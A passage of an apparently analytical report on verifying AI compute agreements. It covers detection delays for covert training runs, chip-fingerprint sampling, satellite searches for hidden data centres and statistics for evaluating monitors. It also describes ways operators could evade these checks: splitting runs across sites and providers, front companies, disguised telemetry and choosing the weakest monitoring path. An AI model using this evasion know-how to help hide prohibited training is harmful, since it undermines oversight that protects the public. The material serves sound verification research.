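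Under these assumptions, very small clusters would take too long to be a threat. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, since the best models will have improved by then. Reaching $10^{25}$ FLOP in that time takes about 530 H100s. The dangerous range is therefore from 530 to 5,700 chips, where a run can finish in a useful time but is too small for the meter to detect before it finishes. Raising the limit to about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, or cutting the meter's noise to less than a third of its current level, would eliminate this range.

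### Testing the assumptions

The 5,700-chip figure is based on the average delay, and individual delays vary widely. A rough calculation using the alarm threshold implied by the simple law suggests that inspectors would detect about 60% of 5,700-chip runs before the runs finished. The detection rate would reach 90% for runs of about 9,400 chips.

The simple law overstates the average delay, especially for small shifts. Under Siegmund's approximation, the critical size falls to about 2,750 chips if the CUSUM is designed for the exact size of the run. Inspectors wouldn't know that size in advance, though. If they used a CUSUM designed for a 10,000-chip run to detect runs of every size, the critical size would be about 4,900 chips.

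The assumption about noise matters most. The square law holds only if a small cluster's meter is as noisy as a large one's. If operators hid small clusters in small businesses, where noise was proportional to the number of chips, every run would produce the same shift of one standard deviation and inspectors would detect it in 16.4 days. Small runs would then be the easiest to stop. If noise grew with the square root of the number of chips, detection would take 57% of the run's length whatever its size. But the operator chooses the building and can put 3,000 chips in the noisiest factory, so inspectors who want a cautious estimate should assume that smaller clusters do not come with less noise.

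It is unclear how well the law fits a detector that looks for the rhythm of training instead of a higher average load. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the main workload always used 90% of the site's peak computing power, so the results don't show how the detection delay grows when the training run is a small part of a busy data centre's workload.

The calculation also stops at the alarm. If authorities need $A$ days after the alarm to shut a site down, they can stop a run in time only if

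$$16.4 \left(\frac{10{,}000}{N}\right)^2 + A < 29 \left(\frac{10{,}000}{N}\right)$$

With a response time of ten days, inspectors can stop a run before it reaches the limit only if it uses between about 7,700 and 21,000 chips. Smaller runs take too long to detect, and larger ones finish before inspectors can respond to the alarm. A 40,000-chip run, for example, triggers the alarm after one day but finishes six days later. If the response takes more than about 13 days, inspectors can't stop any run in time, whatever its size, and in the warehouse case the response took 69 days.

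A faster detector would therefore not help with the largest violations. Inspectors would have to find them before training starts, from evidence of chip purchases or construction, or have agreed powers to suspend work at a site as soon as the detector raises an alarm.

### Sampling chips for inspection

The square law comes from adding up weak evidence from a noisy meter. Inspections of individual chips work differently, because one chip's log can prove a violation. Under Shavit's proposal, each chip logs snapshots of the weights at random times, perhaps once every ten days on average. These snapshots serve as fingerprints of a training run.

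Suppose a share $q$ of the owner's chips took part in a prohibited run, each for $t$ days, with $f$ fingerprints a day. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is $q(1 - e^{-ft})$. If inspectors examine $s$ chips, the probability of finding at least one piece of evidence is

$$p = 1 - \Big(1 - q\,\big(1 - e^{-ft}\big)\Big)^s$$

After a month with $f = 0.1$, about 95% of the chips in the run hold a fingerprint, which gives these probabilities:

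| Share of chips in the run | 25 inspected | 250 inspected | 2,500 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 21% | 91% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 21% | 91% |

For a given share of chips in the covert training run, the total stock hardly affects how many chips inspectors need to examine. If 10,000 of a country's million registered H100s are in the run, inspectors need to examine about 250 chips from the million. They would also need to examine about 250 if 100 chips out of 10,000 were in the run.

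Using fewer chips for longer barely lowers the probability of detection, which depends mainly on the total number of chip-days in the run. With 5,000 chips instead of 10,000, each inspected chip is half as likely to hold evidence, but the run lasts through twice as many monthly inspections, so the two effects almost cancel. Shavit finds that stretching a run to up to 100 times its length, with the same total chip-days, reduces the probability of detection by less than 5%.

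This method may not detect a violation until after the run has ended. A fingerprint taken before the run reached the FLOP limit doesn't prove a violation, since the operator could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, and only within a monitoring period after they end. To detect a run before it finishes, inspectors would have to set the detection threshold at a fraction of the limit and sample continuously.

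Suppose the agreement required operators to declare every run, so that any unexplained fingerprint was evidence, and inspectors examined eight random chips a day out of the million. Applying the formula above day by day gives them a 79% chance of catching the 10,000-chip run before it reached $10^{25}$ FLOP, and an 85% chance for a 5,000-chip run. The smaller run is slightly easier to catch in time because its chips have longer to record fingerprints.

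Lower FLOP limits would make the inspections much more expensive. For a world stock of ten million H100s and a 90% chance of detection, Shavit calculates the number of inspections a year for runs of different sizes:

| Size of run | Inspections a year |
|---|---|
| $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP (DeepMind's Chinchilla, 2022) | 1.33 million |
| $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 77,200 |
| $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | 6,020 |

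Faster chips increase the workload, because the same run needs fewer of them. With chips three times as fast as the H100, finding a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, about twice the stock in that calculation. If those chips are as fast as Shavit assumed, the world would now need about 470 inspectors.

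Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to one run, so that the run used only a tiny share of any one company's chips. The remedy is to sample from all the owners' chips as a single stock, but sampling cannot help with chips missing from the register.

### Hidden sites from 100,000 chips down to 100

Sites that nobody declared get harder to find as they shrink, for reasons that have little to do with statistics. Koopmanschap and Barten compare what satellites and power companies could see of a data centre at different sizes, assuming that the operator makes no effort to hide it:

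| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Sites with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres above this size |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above this size, and millions of other customers |

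The 10,000-chip site stands out because it has cooling towers, which are rare on buildings as small as the one it needs. It takes up only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and in the United States 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1,000-chip site has no cooling towers, and a 100-chip site has the same kind of air conditioning as 43% of American commercial buildings.

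The best test of this reasoning is a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four misses are weak evidence, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a detection rate of up to 53% for small sites. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so satellites might work well for some sites under 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

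The conversion from megawatts to chips adds uncertainty. At 1 kW per chip, as in the table, 10 MW is 10,000 chips. At Parshall's 1.6 kW, it is about 6,000, close to the critical size of 5,700 in the meter calculation. This match is a coincidence, since the meter's noise was invented, but an inspectorate could run two independent monitoring channels and still have no timely way to find a 3,000-chip run, because both are too slow below about the same size.

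An operator who tries to hide can evade detection better than the table suggests. Generating power on site keeps the load out of the utility's records, and keeping the training network off the internet removes its traffic. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents this way, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. For larger sites, they rely on counting chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in the count to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

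### How much a covert project could hide

Smuggling shows that large numbers of chips can disappear from official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). The buyers were evading American export controls, and many may not have been trying to hide from their own government. Still, 660,000 chips would be enough for over 100 clusters of 5,700.

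The most detailed estimates for a future agreement come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its *AI 2040*, a scenario the group recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group estimates that China could secretly divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing. This range corresponds to a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to a reader's comment on the group's *Plan A*, a list of questions for further research. A reply adds that this is before allowing for detection.

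At the rate used for the 29-day run, 1.5 million H100s would perform $10^{25}$ FLOP in under five hours, and $10^{27}$ in 19 days. To stop a covert project of that size from crossing a FLOP limit, inspectors have to find the chips before anyone switches them on.

The *Plan A* scenario sets a different deadline, which is to detect a covert project before it overtakes the rest of the world. A project with so few chips would progress slowly. The scenario's best guess is that with a tenth of the computing power, AI research would take about six times as long to reach superintelligence, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same factor applied again, research with a hundredth of the computing power would take about 36 times as long, or 12 to 64 times using the ends of the interval. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the scenario, says that a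 project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That share is slightly above the top of the scenario's own range, so this is a pessimistic case.

Even a poor search is useful if inspectors have a decade to carry it out. If they had a 20% chance of finding the project each year, independently of earlier years, they would have an 89% chance of finding it within ten years. The same search would have less than a 2% chance of finding it in any given month.

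Inspectors therefore have five hours or ten years, depending on what the agreement is supposed to prevent. The ten-year deadline is much less certain. It rests on a forecast of how AI research responds to a shortage of chips, and AI Futures Project says many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects. Ten years would also be the wrong deadline for a model that is dangerous without being the world's best, such as one that helps people build biological weapons.

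### One violation in many pieces

An operator with enough chips for a quick run can make it harder to detect by splitting it between sites. Suppose the operator divides the 10,000 H100s equally between two factories, each with its own meter and the same noise as before. Each meter's reading then shifts by half a standard deviation, and a CUSUM on either meter takes 66 days to detect the shift, while the combined run still finishes in 29.

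Inspectors who knew which two factories to combine could add up the evidence from both meters. The divergence would be $2 \times 0.5^2/2 = 0.25$ and the delay about 33 days instead of 66, which is still too late. If the chips are spread evenly over $m$ factories, the delay is $16.4\,m^2$ days when inspectors watch each meter separately and $16.4\,m$ days when they combine the meters from those $m$ factories.

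Finding the right pair among 1,000 factories by trial and error means testing 499,500 pairs. Doing this without raising more than the original 100 false alarms a year requires a much higher threshold. Detecting the right pair then takes about 58 days, hardly better than watching each factory alone. Evidence that links particular sites, such as a shared owner or a joint order of chips, could therefore save more time than a better detector.

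Cloud companies already have that kind of evidence, because they know who rents their chips. Seferis and Fist use it to detect a run that a customer has split among several jobs or providers. Their method has two steps:

1. Each provider classifies every job by its total FLOP, its FLOP per second and the speed of the connections between its chips. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as potential training. The threshold for total FLOP is far below the legal limit, such as $10^{24}$ for a limit of $10^{26}$, so that the pieces of a larger run don't slip through.
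2. A central body adds up each customer's suspect jobs. It combines jobs that run one after another, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total FLOP or the FLOP per second is too high, somebody inspects the customer.

The operator in the earlier example splits a run of $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP among three providers, using 10,000 H100s for about 19 days at each. Customers have to reserve hardware in advance, so the central body could see that the first two jobs add up to more than $10^{25}$ FLOP as soon as the operator booked the second, at least nine days before the run crossed the limit.

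The test on FLOP per second would raise the alarm even earlier. Seferis and Fist want its threshold low enough that nobody could train a frontier model below it in less than three or four years. For a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP and a period of three years, the threshold is only about 260 H100s, so the test would flag the first job immediately. It would also flag every other customer using more than 260 H100s, even one that only answered users' questions, because it counts any high rate as potential training. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer violations, and argue that only a few companies can afford frontier training. That argument was reasonable for the $10^{26}$ limit they had in mind, where the threshold would be about 2,600 H100s, but it gets weaker as the limit falls.

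They also reason that an operator can't defeat the method by disguising a job with fake activity, because the job must still do the computation that training needs. The exception is a run whose parts hardly communicate. Experiments have cut the traffic between sites about 500-fold, though with only four servers of eight chips each. Seferis and Fist think even a thousandfold cut would leave visible traffic in a frontier run, and that the method would fail only if developers could train the parts almost independently and combine them at the end.

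This whole argument rests on assumptions about what providers can record. The paper reports no trial on real jobs, so the method has no measured sensitivity or false-alarm rate. The method also adds up jobs by customer, so an operator with three front companies would look like three customers unless identity checks connected them. It doesn't cover chips in a hidden warehouse, because no provider keeps records of their use.

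### Falling compute needs

Every size in these calculations depends on how much computation a dangerous model takes, and that amount is falling. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the FLOP needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. Suppose negotiators lower the limit at the same rate, starting from $10^{25}$, so that it keeps covering the same models. With the meter from the factory example, the dangerous range would widen at both ends:

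| | FLOP limit | Fewest H100s that finish in 18 months | Time to finish on 10,000 H100s | Smallest run detected in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10^{25}$ | 530 | 29 days | 5,700 H100s |
| After one year | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 180 | 9.6 days | 17,000 H100s |
| After two years | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | 60 | 3.2 days | 51,000 H100s |

Inspectors could initially detect the 10,000-chip run almost two weeks before it finished, but only six months later, such a run would finish before the average alarm. Keeping the limit at $10^{25}$ would nominally avoid the problem, but models that were too dangerous to allow at the start would become legal to train.

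Shavit argued in 2023 that the models of greatest concern are the most advanced ones, which will keep needing huge training runs, and expected such runs to remain detectable with few inspections. This argument looks less secure as compute needs fall. If they fall threefold a year, the rate Seferis and Fist cite, a model that takes $10^{27}$ FLOP to train today would take about $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ in two years. That is about 320 days of training on 10,000 H100s, so a covert operator with up-to-date methods could finish well within 18 months. More advanced models might exist by then, but this one would be as capable as it is today.

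A covert project may not have the best methods, though. Developers may need many experiments to find a method that reduces the compute needed for the final run, and those experiments use chips too.

Sampling gets harder at the same rate as the limit falls. Even if the number of chips stayed the same, the 232 inspectors in Shavit's example would become about 700 after one year and 2,100 after two. Better hardware adds to the problem by fitting the same computation into a smaller building. Astral Codex Ten predicts that within a few decades a dangerous AI could be trained on a university department's hardware, at which point states that distrust each other could not verify any agreement.

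Controls on the supply of chips should last longer than the search for hidden sites, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first. They point out that tracking a chip from the factory to a monitored data centre works the same way whatever the FLOP limit, and that only a handful of companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. However, tracking new chips wouldn't recover those smuggled before tracking began. If compute needs fall by two-thirds each year, then two years from now 1,000 of those smuggled chips will be able to do what takes 9,000 today.

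## Testing a monitor when no violation is known and violators adapt

The detection delays calculated so far for covert training come from formulas, simulations and invented meter readings. With no agreement in force, there are no past violations to check them against, and a future violator would study the monitor and try to evade it. Health agencies evaluate surveillance mostly by how it handled real outbreaks, so their evaluation methods may not work for covert training.

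### Do the public health methods carry over?

The argument that they do has four premises:

- Outbreaks recur, so evaluators can count how many a system detects and how quickly.
- An outbreak starts when it does whether or not anyone is watching.
- Past data without outbreaks show what is normal.
- The people who supply the data want someone to find the outbreak.

All four are doubtful for covert training, as they were for the deliberate pathogen releases that health departments were trying to detect in the early 2000s.

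Covert runs may be too rare for inspectors to calculate a monitor's sensitivity from them. Biological attacks are just as rare. *A software tool for creating simulated outbreaks to benchmark surveillance systems* mentions two notable cases of infection with biological warfare agents: an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Nordin, Goodman and colleagues (2005), in *Simulated Anthrax Attacks and Syndromic Surveillance*, concluded that evaluators had to model hypothetical attacks instead. Evaluators of compute monitoring have an advantage because permitted training runs take place every day and produce the same meter readings as prohibited ones. They can use these runs to measure how often a sensor detects training that nobody is hiding.

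An operator can also start a run when the monitor is least likely to detect it. Someone planning an anthrax attack could likewise choose the flu season, and *Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks* notes that detection depends on the time of year and the day of the week. A test should therefore cover every possible starting date and report the worst result. If a monitor detects 90% of runs that start in summer and 50% of those that start in winter, an operator who knows this can start in winter and have a 50% chance of being detected, even though the average is 70%. Waiting six months for winter would leave the operator's chips idle, and 10,000 H100s could complete six runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP in that time.

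Clean baseline data are harder to guarantee, because inspectors can't be sure that no covert training was running while they recorded a site's normal power use. Parshall found this problem in a method that compares a site's total power supply with the readings from meters downstream. A cluster that is already running when monitoring starts becomes part of the baseline, and shows up only when it stops or restarts. Inspectors could search a site before they calibrate its monitor, or use a baseline from similar sites that they have already searched. Public health has a milder version of this problem. According to *in silico Surveillance*, detection algorithms learn from brief historical samples that don't cover every possible background.

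The last premise fails most clearly, because the operator of a covert run has a strong reason to send false data. Inspectors can use evidence outside the operator's control, such as readings from a utility's meter. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could presume a violation when somebody refuses to cooperate, as nuclear inspectors can, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. Large projects also involve people who might reveal them. Parshall estimates that a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP on 16-chip clusters would need about 130 host businesses.

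Deliberate releases are a weaker precedent for this premise than for the others. Someone who releases anthrax can't stop the victims from going to hospital, where doctors want to report what they see, but an operator may be able to hide an entire training run. The precedent also shows only that officials found a way to evaluate their systems, not that the results were right. *Evaluating Syndromic Surveillance Systems* says that few systems appear to have been thoroughly evaluated for what they can detect and how fast.

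The definitions of delay, sensitivity and false alarms from disease surveillance can still be used, because they don't depend on how violators behave. But a sensitivity measured on operators who weren't hiding anything can't be applied to violators who adapt to avoid detection.

### Simulated violations in real data

When there is no real attack to test on, evaluators usually simulate one. *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 63 evaluations, of which 73% used only real outbreaks, 17% only synthetic ones and 10% both. Synthetic data were more common in evaluations of syndromic and bioterrorism systems, at 38%. In one example, researchers inserted 233 week-long outbreaks into emergency room records that contained no known outbreaks, and varied the size of the inserted outbreaks while holding the false-alarm rate constant.

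With simulated outbreaks, the evaluator knows exactly when each one began and can create as many as the analysis needs. Real data rarely allow this, even for natural diseases. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of the Performances of an Algorithm for Detecting Abnormal Disease-Related Features in Cattle Mortality Records* describes how researchers first planned to use the French bluetongue epidemics of 2008–2009. They had the date of every official notification, but suspected that farmers and vets had missed many early cases of an unfamiliar disease, so they simulated outbreaks instead. Watkins and colleagues point out that evaluators using historical data will also count an alarm as false if it detects a real outbreak that nobody noticed at the time.

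Simulations can't show whether real events resemble them, but they are more convincing when they expose a weakness. Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, found that when syndromic surveillance detected a substantial share of simulated attacks before doctors diagnosed them, it also produced false alarms.

Parshall has carried out the closest equivalent for compute monitoring, adding the recorded power use of AI jobs to recordings from three meters on Caltech's campus. For each meter and season, the software used one week of data to learn the normal load and a second week to set a threshold meant to give one false alarm a day. Parshall then tested it on the following two weeks. The software detected a 16-chip cluster in nearly every hour or in hardly any, depending on how the cluster was connected to the power supply.

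The real background mattered as much as the simulated cluster. Each two-week test should have produced about 14 false alarms. Across 18 combinations of meter, season and software setting, the actual number ranged from 1 to 178, because the ordinary load had changed since the calibration. In a related test, a single jump in the load during the calibration week set the threshold so high that the software detected no clusters at one meter that month. Evaluators would probably have missed both problems if they had simulated the background too.

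The test uses only a few jobs and one campus, and its power figures come from software on the chips, which doesn't measure what a server draws at the wall. Parshall says AI wrote the appendix that describes the test.

### Staged exercises, known sites and past programmes

A simulation tests software, but detection delay also depends on the people who review the alarms. An inspectorate could test both by staging a violation without telling its analysts. It might hire an outside team to run 16 H100s in an ordinary office building, or arrange for a declared data centre to carry out a mock prohibited run. Physicists did something similar in September 2010, when a small team secretly added a false signal to the data from the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors. Their colleagues analysed it for about six months before learning it was a test.

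Such an exercise would measure the whole interval from onset to site visit, including delays from alarms that staff wrongly dismiss. It would be a weaker test of whistleblowing, because participants in an authorised test have nothing to expose. The hired team would also lack a government's budget and couldn't spend years buying chips through front companies. No such exercise appears to have been published for compute monitoring, though Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and red teaming, in which a team plays the violator.

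Researchers can test a search method on data centres whose locations they already know. In one such test, the satellite program recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The result depends on how much the searchers know beforehand. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, staff at Epoch AI looked through satellite images of the county and quickly recognised the buildings. They had only one county to search, out of about 3,000 in the United States. Known sites are also mostly large, and their owners weren't hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten say active concealment is under-investigated in their own analysis. In a fairer test, one team would compile a list of data centres from electricity records while another searched without seeing it.

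Past covert programmes are the only cases with real motives and real concealment. Iraq secretly enriched uranium in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared nuclear material, and inspectors learned how large the programme was only after the Gulf War of 1991. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* says that sophisticated proliferators too often evade detection by using front companies and forged documents, but that they leave traces in public records. Such cases can show which kinds of evidence revealed a programme. They can't be used to estimate sensitivity, because nobody knows how many programmes were never found. The observed detection delays are biased for the same reason.

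Electricity theft is far more common. Malaysia's national utility detected 5,133 thefts through smart meters between 2021 and 2025, according to Parshall. That is enough cases to show whether thieves change their methods after a utility installs new meters. An AI inspectorate would want to know something similar about how violators respond to new monitoring.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a monitor detects all $n$ runs in a test. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of a perfect result is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

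$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 30 trials without a miss, the miss rate could still be 9.5%. Proving a high sensitivity takes many more trials, especially if the monitor misses any:

| Sensitivity to show with 95% confidence | Trials with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Good monitors often fail the shortest test, which has 59 trials and allows no misses. A monitor with a true sensitivity of 99% has only a 55% chance of passing it, but an 87% chance of passing a test of 124 trials that allows two misses.

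These figures assume that the trials are independent. If evaluators run ten trials at each of six sites, and results at the same site have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 trials give only as much information as about 11 independent ones. Even if the monitor detected every violation in these trials, its true miss rate could be as high as about 24%. Evaluators should therefore prefer new sites and new disguises to more repetitions of the old ones.

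Full-size trials would also be expensive. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a 29-day run on 10,000 H100s costs about $14 million, and 59 such runs would cost over $800 million. If each run lasted one day, the total would be about $28 million. An inspectorate could do most of its testing with short runs and recorded data, and keep a few full-size exercises for the stages that involve people.

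False alarms are much easier to measure, because every day of monitoring a site with no violation provides data. Thirty facility-years without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per facility every ten years. A thousand facilities would provide that much data in 11 days, though Parshall's results suggest spreading those days over several seasons.

### Testing in repeated rounds

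Trials cover only the disguises that somebody has thought of, no matter how many are run. Evaluators can find more disguises by having an attacker and a defender take turns. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) did this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Their software reads nine standard measurements, such as power, temperature and memory use, from a chip once a second and judges whether the chip is training a model.

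The researchers carried out 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, including 421 disguised training runs. In each of five rounds, they devised new disguises to beat the current classifier, then retrained it on the results. This produced 20 families of concealment methods. Across all runs, the classifier was 98.2% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 3.1%.

The classifier always detected disguises it had trained on, but new ones were harder to detect. The table gives the range of detection rates before retraining, and the range after retraining for disguises held out of the training data.

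| Round | Before retraining | After retraining, on unfamiliar disguises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | 71–100% | 98–100% |
| 5 | 6–100% | 43–87% |

In the last round, the attacker could examine the classifier's internals. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator, and call it a disaster scenario. They conclude that the defender has the advantage overall, because training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same data, and an operator can't avoid that without giving up training. The classifier also detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training on several chips, which more closely resembles a large covert run. The lowest detection rate, 43%, was for light further training of an existing model.

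The middle column may better indicate how well an inspectorate would do against a new disguise. Inspectors can't retrain a classifier on a disguise until they discover it, and a successful operator wouldn't reveal it. In the study, the same two people designed the attacks and the defence, so the defender always learned about each disguise.

The study also barely measures detection delay. The runs averaged about five minutes of chip time and used at most eight chips, and the classifier judged them in 30-second windows. At a false-positive rate of 3.1% per window, each chip would give about 88 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine evidence from many windows. Nobody has tested how long this classifier would then take to detect a disguised run. The results also assume that the operator can't tamper with the measurements, and preventing tampering would require secure hardware.

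### The weakest path

The retrained classifier detected an average of 92% of unseen disguises across the 20 families. That would be a good estimate of the detection rate if operators chose their disguise at random. An operator who knew the results would choose the family with a detection rate of 43%.

Baker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole agreements. Inspectors have to check that declared models and outputs come from the declared computation, that test results are genuine, that operators account for all computing at known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres. An operator who wants to avoid detection will cheat where the chance of getting caught is lowest, so the weakest check determines how likely inspectors are to catch a violation.

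Suppose a covert run has a 99% chance of detection in a declared data centre, 90% on rented chips and 30% at a hidden site. The average is 73%, but a well-informed operator faces 30%. Raising the 99% to 100% would make no difference to that operator. A second, independent channel that also detects 30% of runs at hidden sites would raise the overall figure to

$$1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$$

The same logic applies to detection delay. If the average delays on the three paths were 1, 5 and 120 days, inspectors should plan for 120 days rather than the overall average of 42, because a violator could choose the path where detection is slowest. Worst-case delay is the safer criterion for a regime that has to stop determined violators, whether they choose a path or a starting date.

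Hidden sites are probably the weakest path at present. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that inspectors who can't find these sites monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show". Baker and colleagues acknowledge an exception to the weakest-path rule, since an operator could combine violations that are each too small to notice and spread across several paths. Inspectors would then need to add up the evidence from all the paths.

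A path also has to be practical. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that someone could in principle hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, where they would be hard to find. But large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, and satellites could watch the shipyards and cable-laying vessels during construction. Similarly, the best disguise Kimpson and colleagues found against a power meter takes 93% more compute. Evaluators should look for the weakest path among those that would give the operator a useful model in time.

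A monitor can prepare for some worst cases with a practical number of inspections. Parshall calculates that if an operator split a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP among 16-chip clusters, about 2,600 random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. Allowing for small clusters hidden at much larger hosts raises the number to about 6,700. For a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, the worst case requires about 40,000 inspections a year, more than the yearly number of US workplace safety inspections.

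### Would modest odds be enough?

Real operators know less than the one in this argument. They can't measure their own chance of being caught, and may not know which path is weakest. They are also limited to the chips, buildings and staff they have. An operator who thinks the chance of detection at a hidden site is between 10% and 80% may decide not to try, even if the true figure is 30%.

Parshall uses a simple model of deterrence from *Compliance Quantified*, a textbook by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty. Let $G$ be the gain from a successful violation, $F$ the penalty and $P$ the probability of getting caught. A rational operator violates the agreement only if the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, $(1-P)\,G > P F$, or

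$$P < \frac{G}{G+F}$$

A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter if the penalty equals the gain, and a 20% chance is enough if the penalty is four times the gain. On this view, the path with a 30% chance of detection is acceptable if the penalty is at least 2.3 times the gain.

This is a good reason not to demand near-perfect detection for every violation, but it depends on the size of the gain and on what happens after detection, neither of which inspectors control. A government that expects a secret model to be worth nineteen times the penalty will go ahead unless the chance of detection is at least 95%. The formula also assumes that an operator who gets caught gains nothing, which is plausible only if inspectors stop the run or seize every copy of the model.

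If detection comes too late to stop the operator from keeping the model, the gain $G$ is certain, and the operator goes ahead whenever it exceeds the expected penalty, $P F$. A 30% chance of detection then deters the operator only if the penalty is at least 3.3 times the gain. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain detection won't deter the operator.

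## How to report detection delay

The mean delay of detected violations leaves out the ones inspectors missed, which are often the best hidden. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated the most effective way to hide training from a power meter, their detector flagged 44% of 200 runs within one hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within 24. The mean delay of the flagged runs was between 1.2 and 6.0 hours, depending on when the alarms came within each period. If the researchers had stopped watching after one hour, the mean would have been under an hour with the same detector, so an inspectorate that reports only this mean can lower it by ending its monitoring sooner.

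### Including the undetected violations

After 24 hours, 26 of the 200 runs remained unflagged, so the researchers know only that the delays for those runs exceed 24 hours. Statisticians call such observations right-censored. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) warn in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* that leaving out right-censored cases makes the estimated delay too short.

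The Kaplan–Meier curve includes them. It estimates the share of violations still undetected after time $t$:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of violations detected at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still undetected and under observation just before $t_i$. An undetected violation counts in $n_i$ until observation of it ends.

In the power study, the researchers watched every run for the same 24 hours, so the curve is simply the share not yet flagged. It becomes more useful when observation times differ. Suppose an inspectorate stages ten covert runs to test its analysts, and has to stop some of them early because the owner wants the chips back:

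| Day | Event | Runs under observation just before | Estimated share still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Detected | 10 | 90% |
| 8 | Detected | 9 | 80% |
| 10 | Stopped | 8 | 80% |
| 15 | Detected | 7 | 69% |
| 20 | Stopped | 6 | 69% |
| 30 | Detected | 5 | 55% |
| 45 | Stopped | 4 | 55% |
| 50 | Detected | 3 | 37% |
| 60 | Last two stopped | 2 | 37% |

The five detected runs have a mean delay of 21 days. The median over all runs is day 50, when the curve falls to 50% or below.

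This calculation assumes that the runs stopped early were no harder to detect than the others. If the organisers had stopped the runs that seemed least likely to be detected, the curve would overstate the share detected. A real run that finishes training before a power meter detects it should be counted as a miss for that meter, not as censored, because the meter can't detect a run that is over. If the runs that stopped on days 10, 20 and 45 had finished training, the share detected by day 60 would be 50%, rather than the 63% given by the curve.

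### Medians and restricted means

A median delay over all violations exists only if inspectors detect at least half of them. In the power study, the median is between one and six hours, and the 90th percentile is more than 24 hours. Both figures include the undetected runs, and nobody has to guess how long those would have taken to detect.

A mean delay over all violations requires a guess about the delays that outlast the observation period. *Estimation of Heterogeneous Restricted Mean Survival Time Using Random Forest*, a paper on medical statistics, splits the mean into one part from times within the observation period and another from longer times, which the data can't supply. In the power study, the evidence against 25 of the 200 runs would never have built up to an alarm, so the mean over all 200 is infinite.

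The restricted mean avoids this problem by counting every delay only up to a chosen horizon $t^*$. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend it for clinical trials and define it as the area under the survival curve:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(T, t^*)\big] = \int_0^{t^*} S(t)\, dt$$

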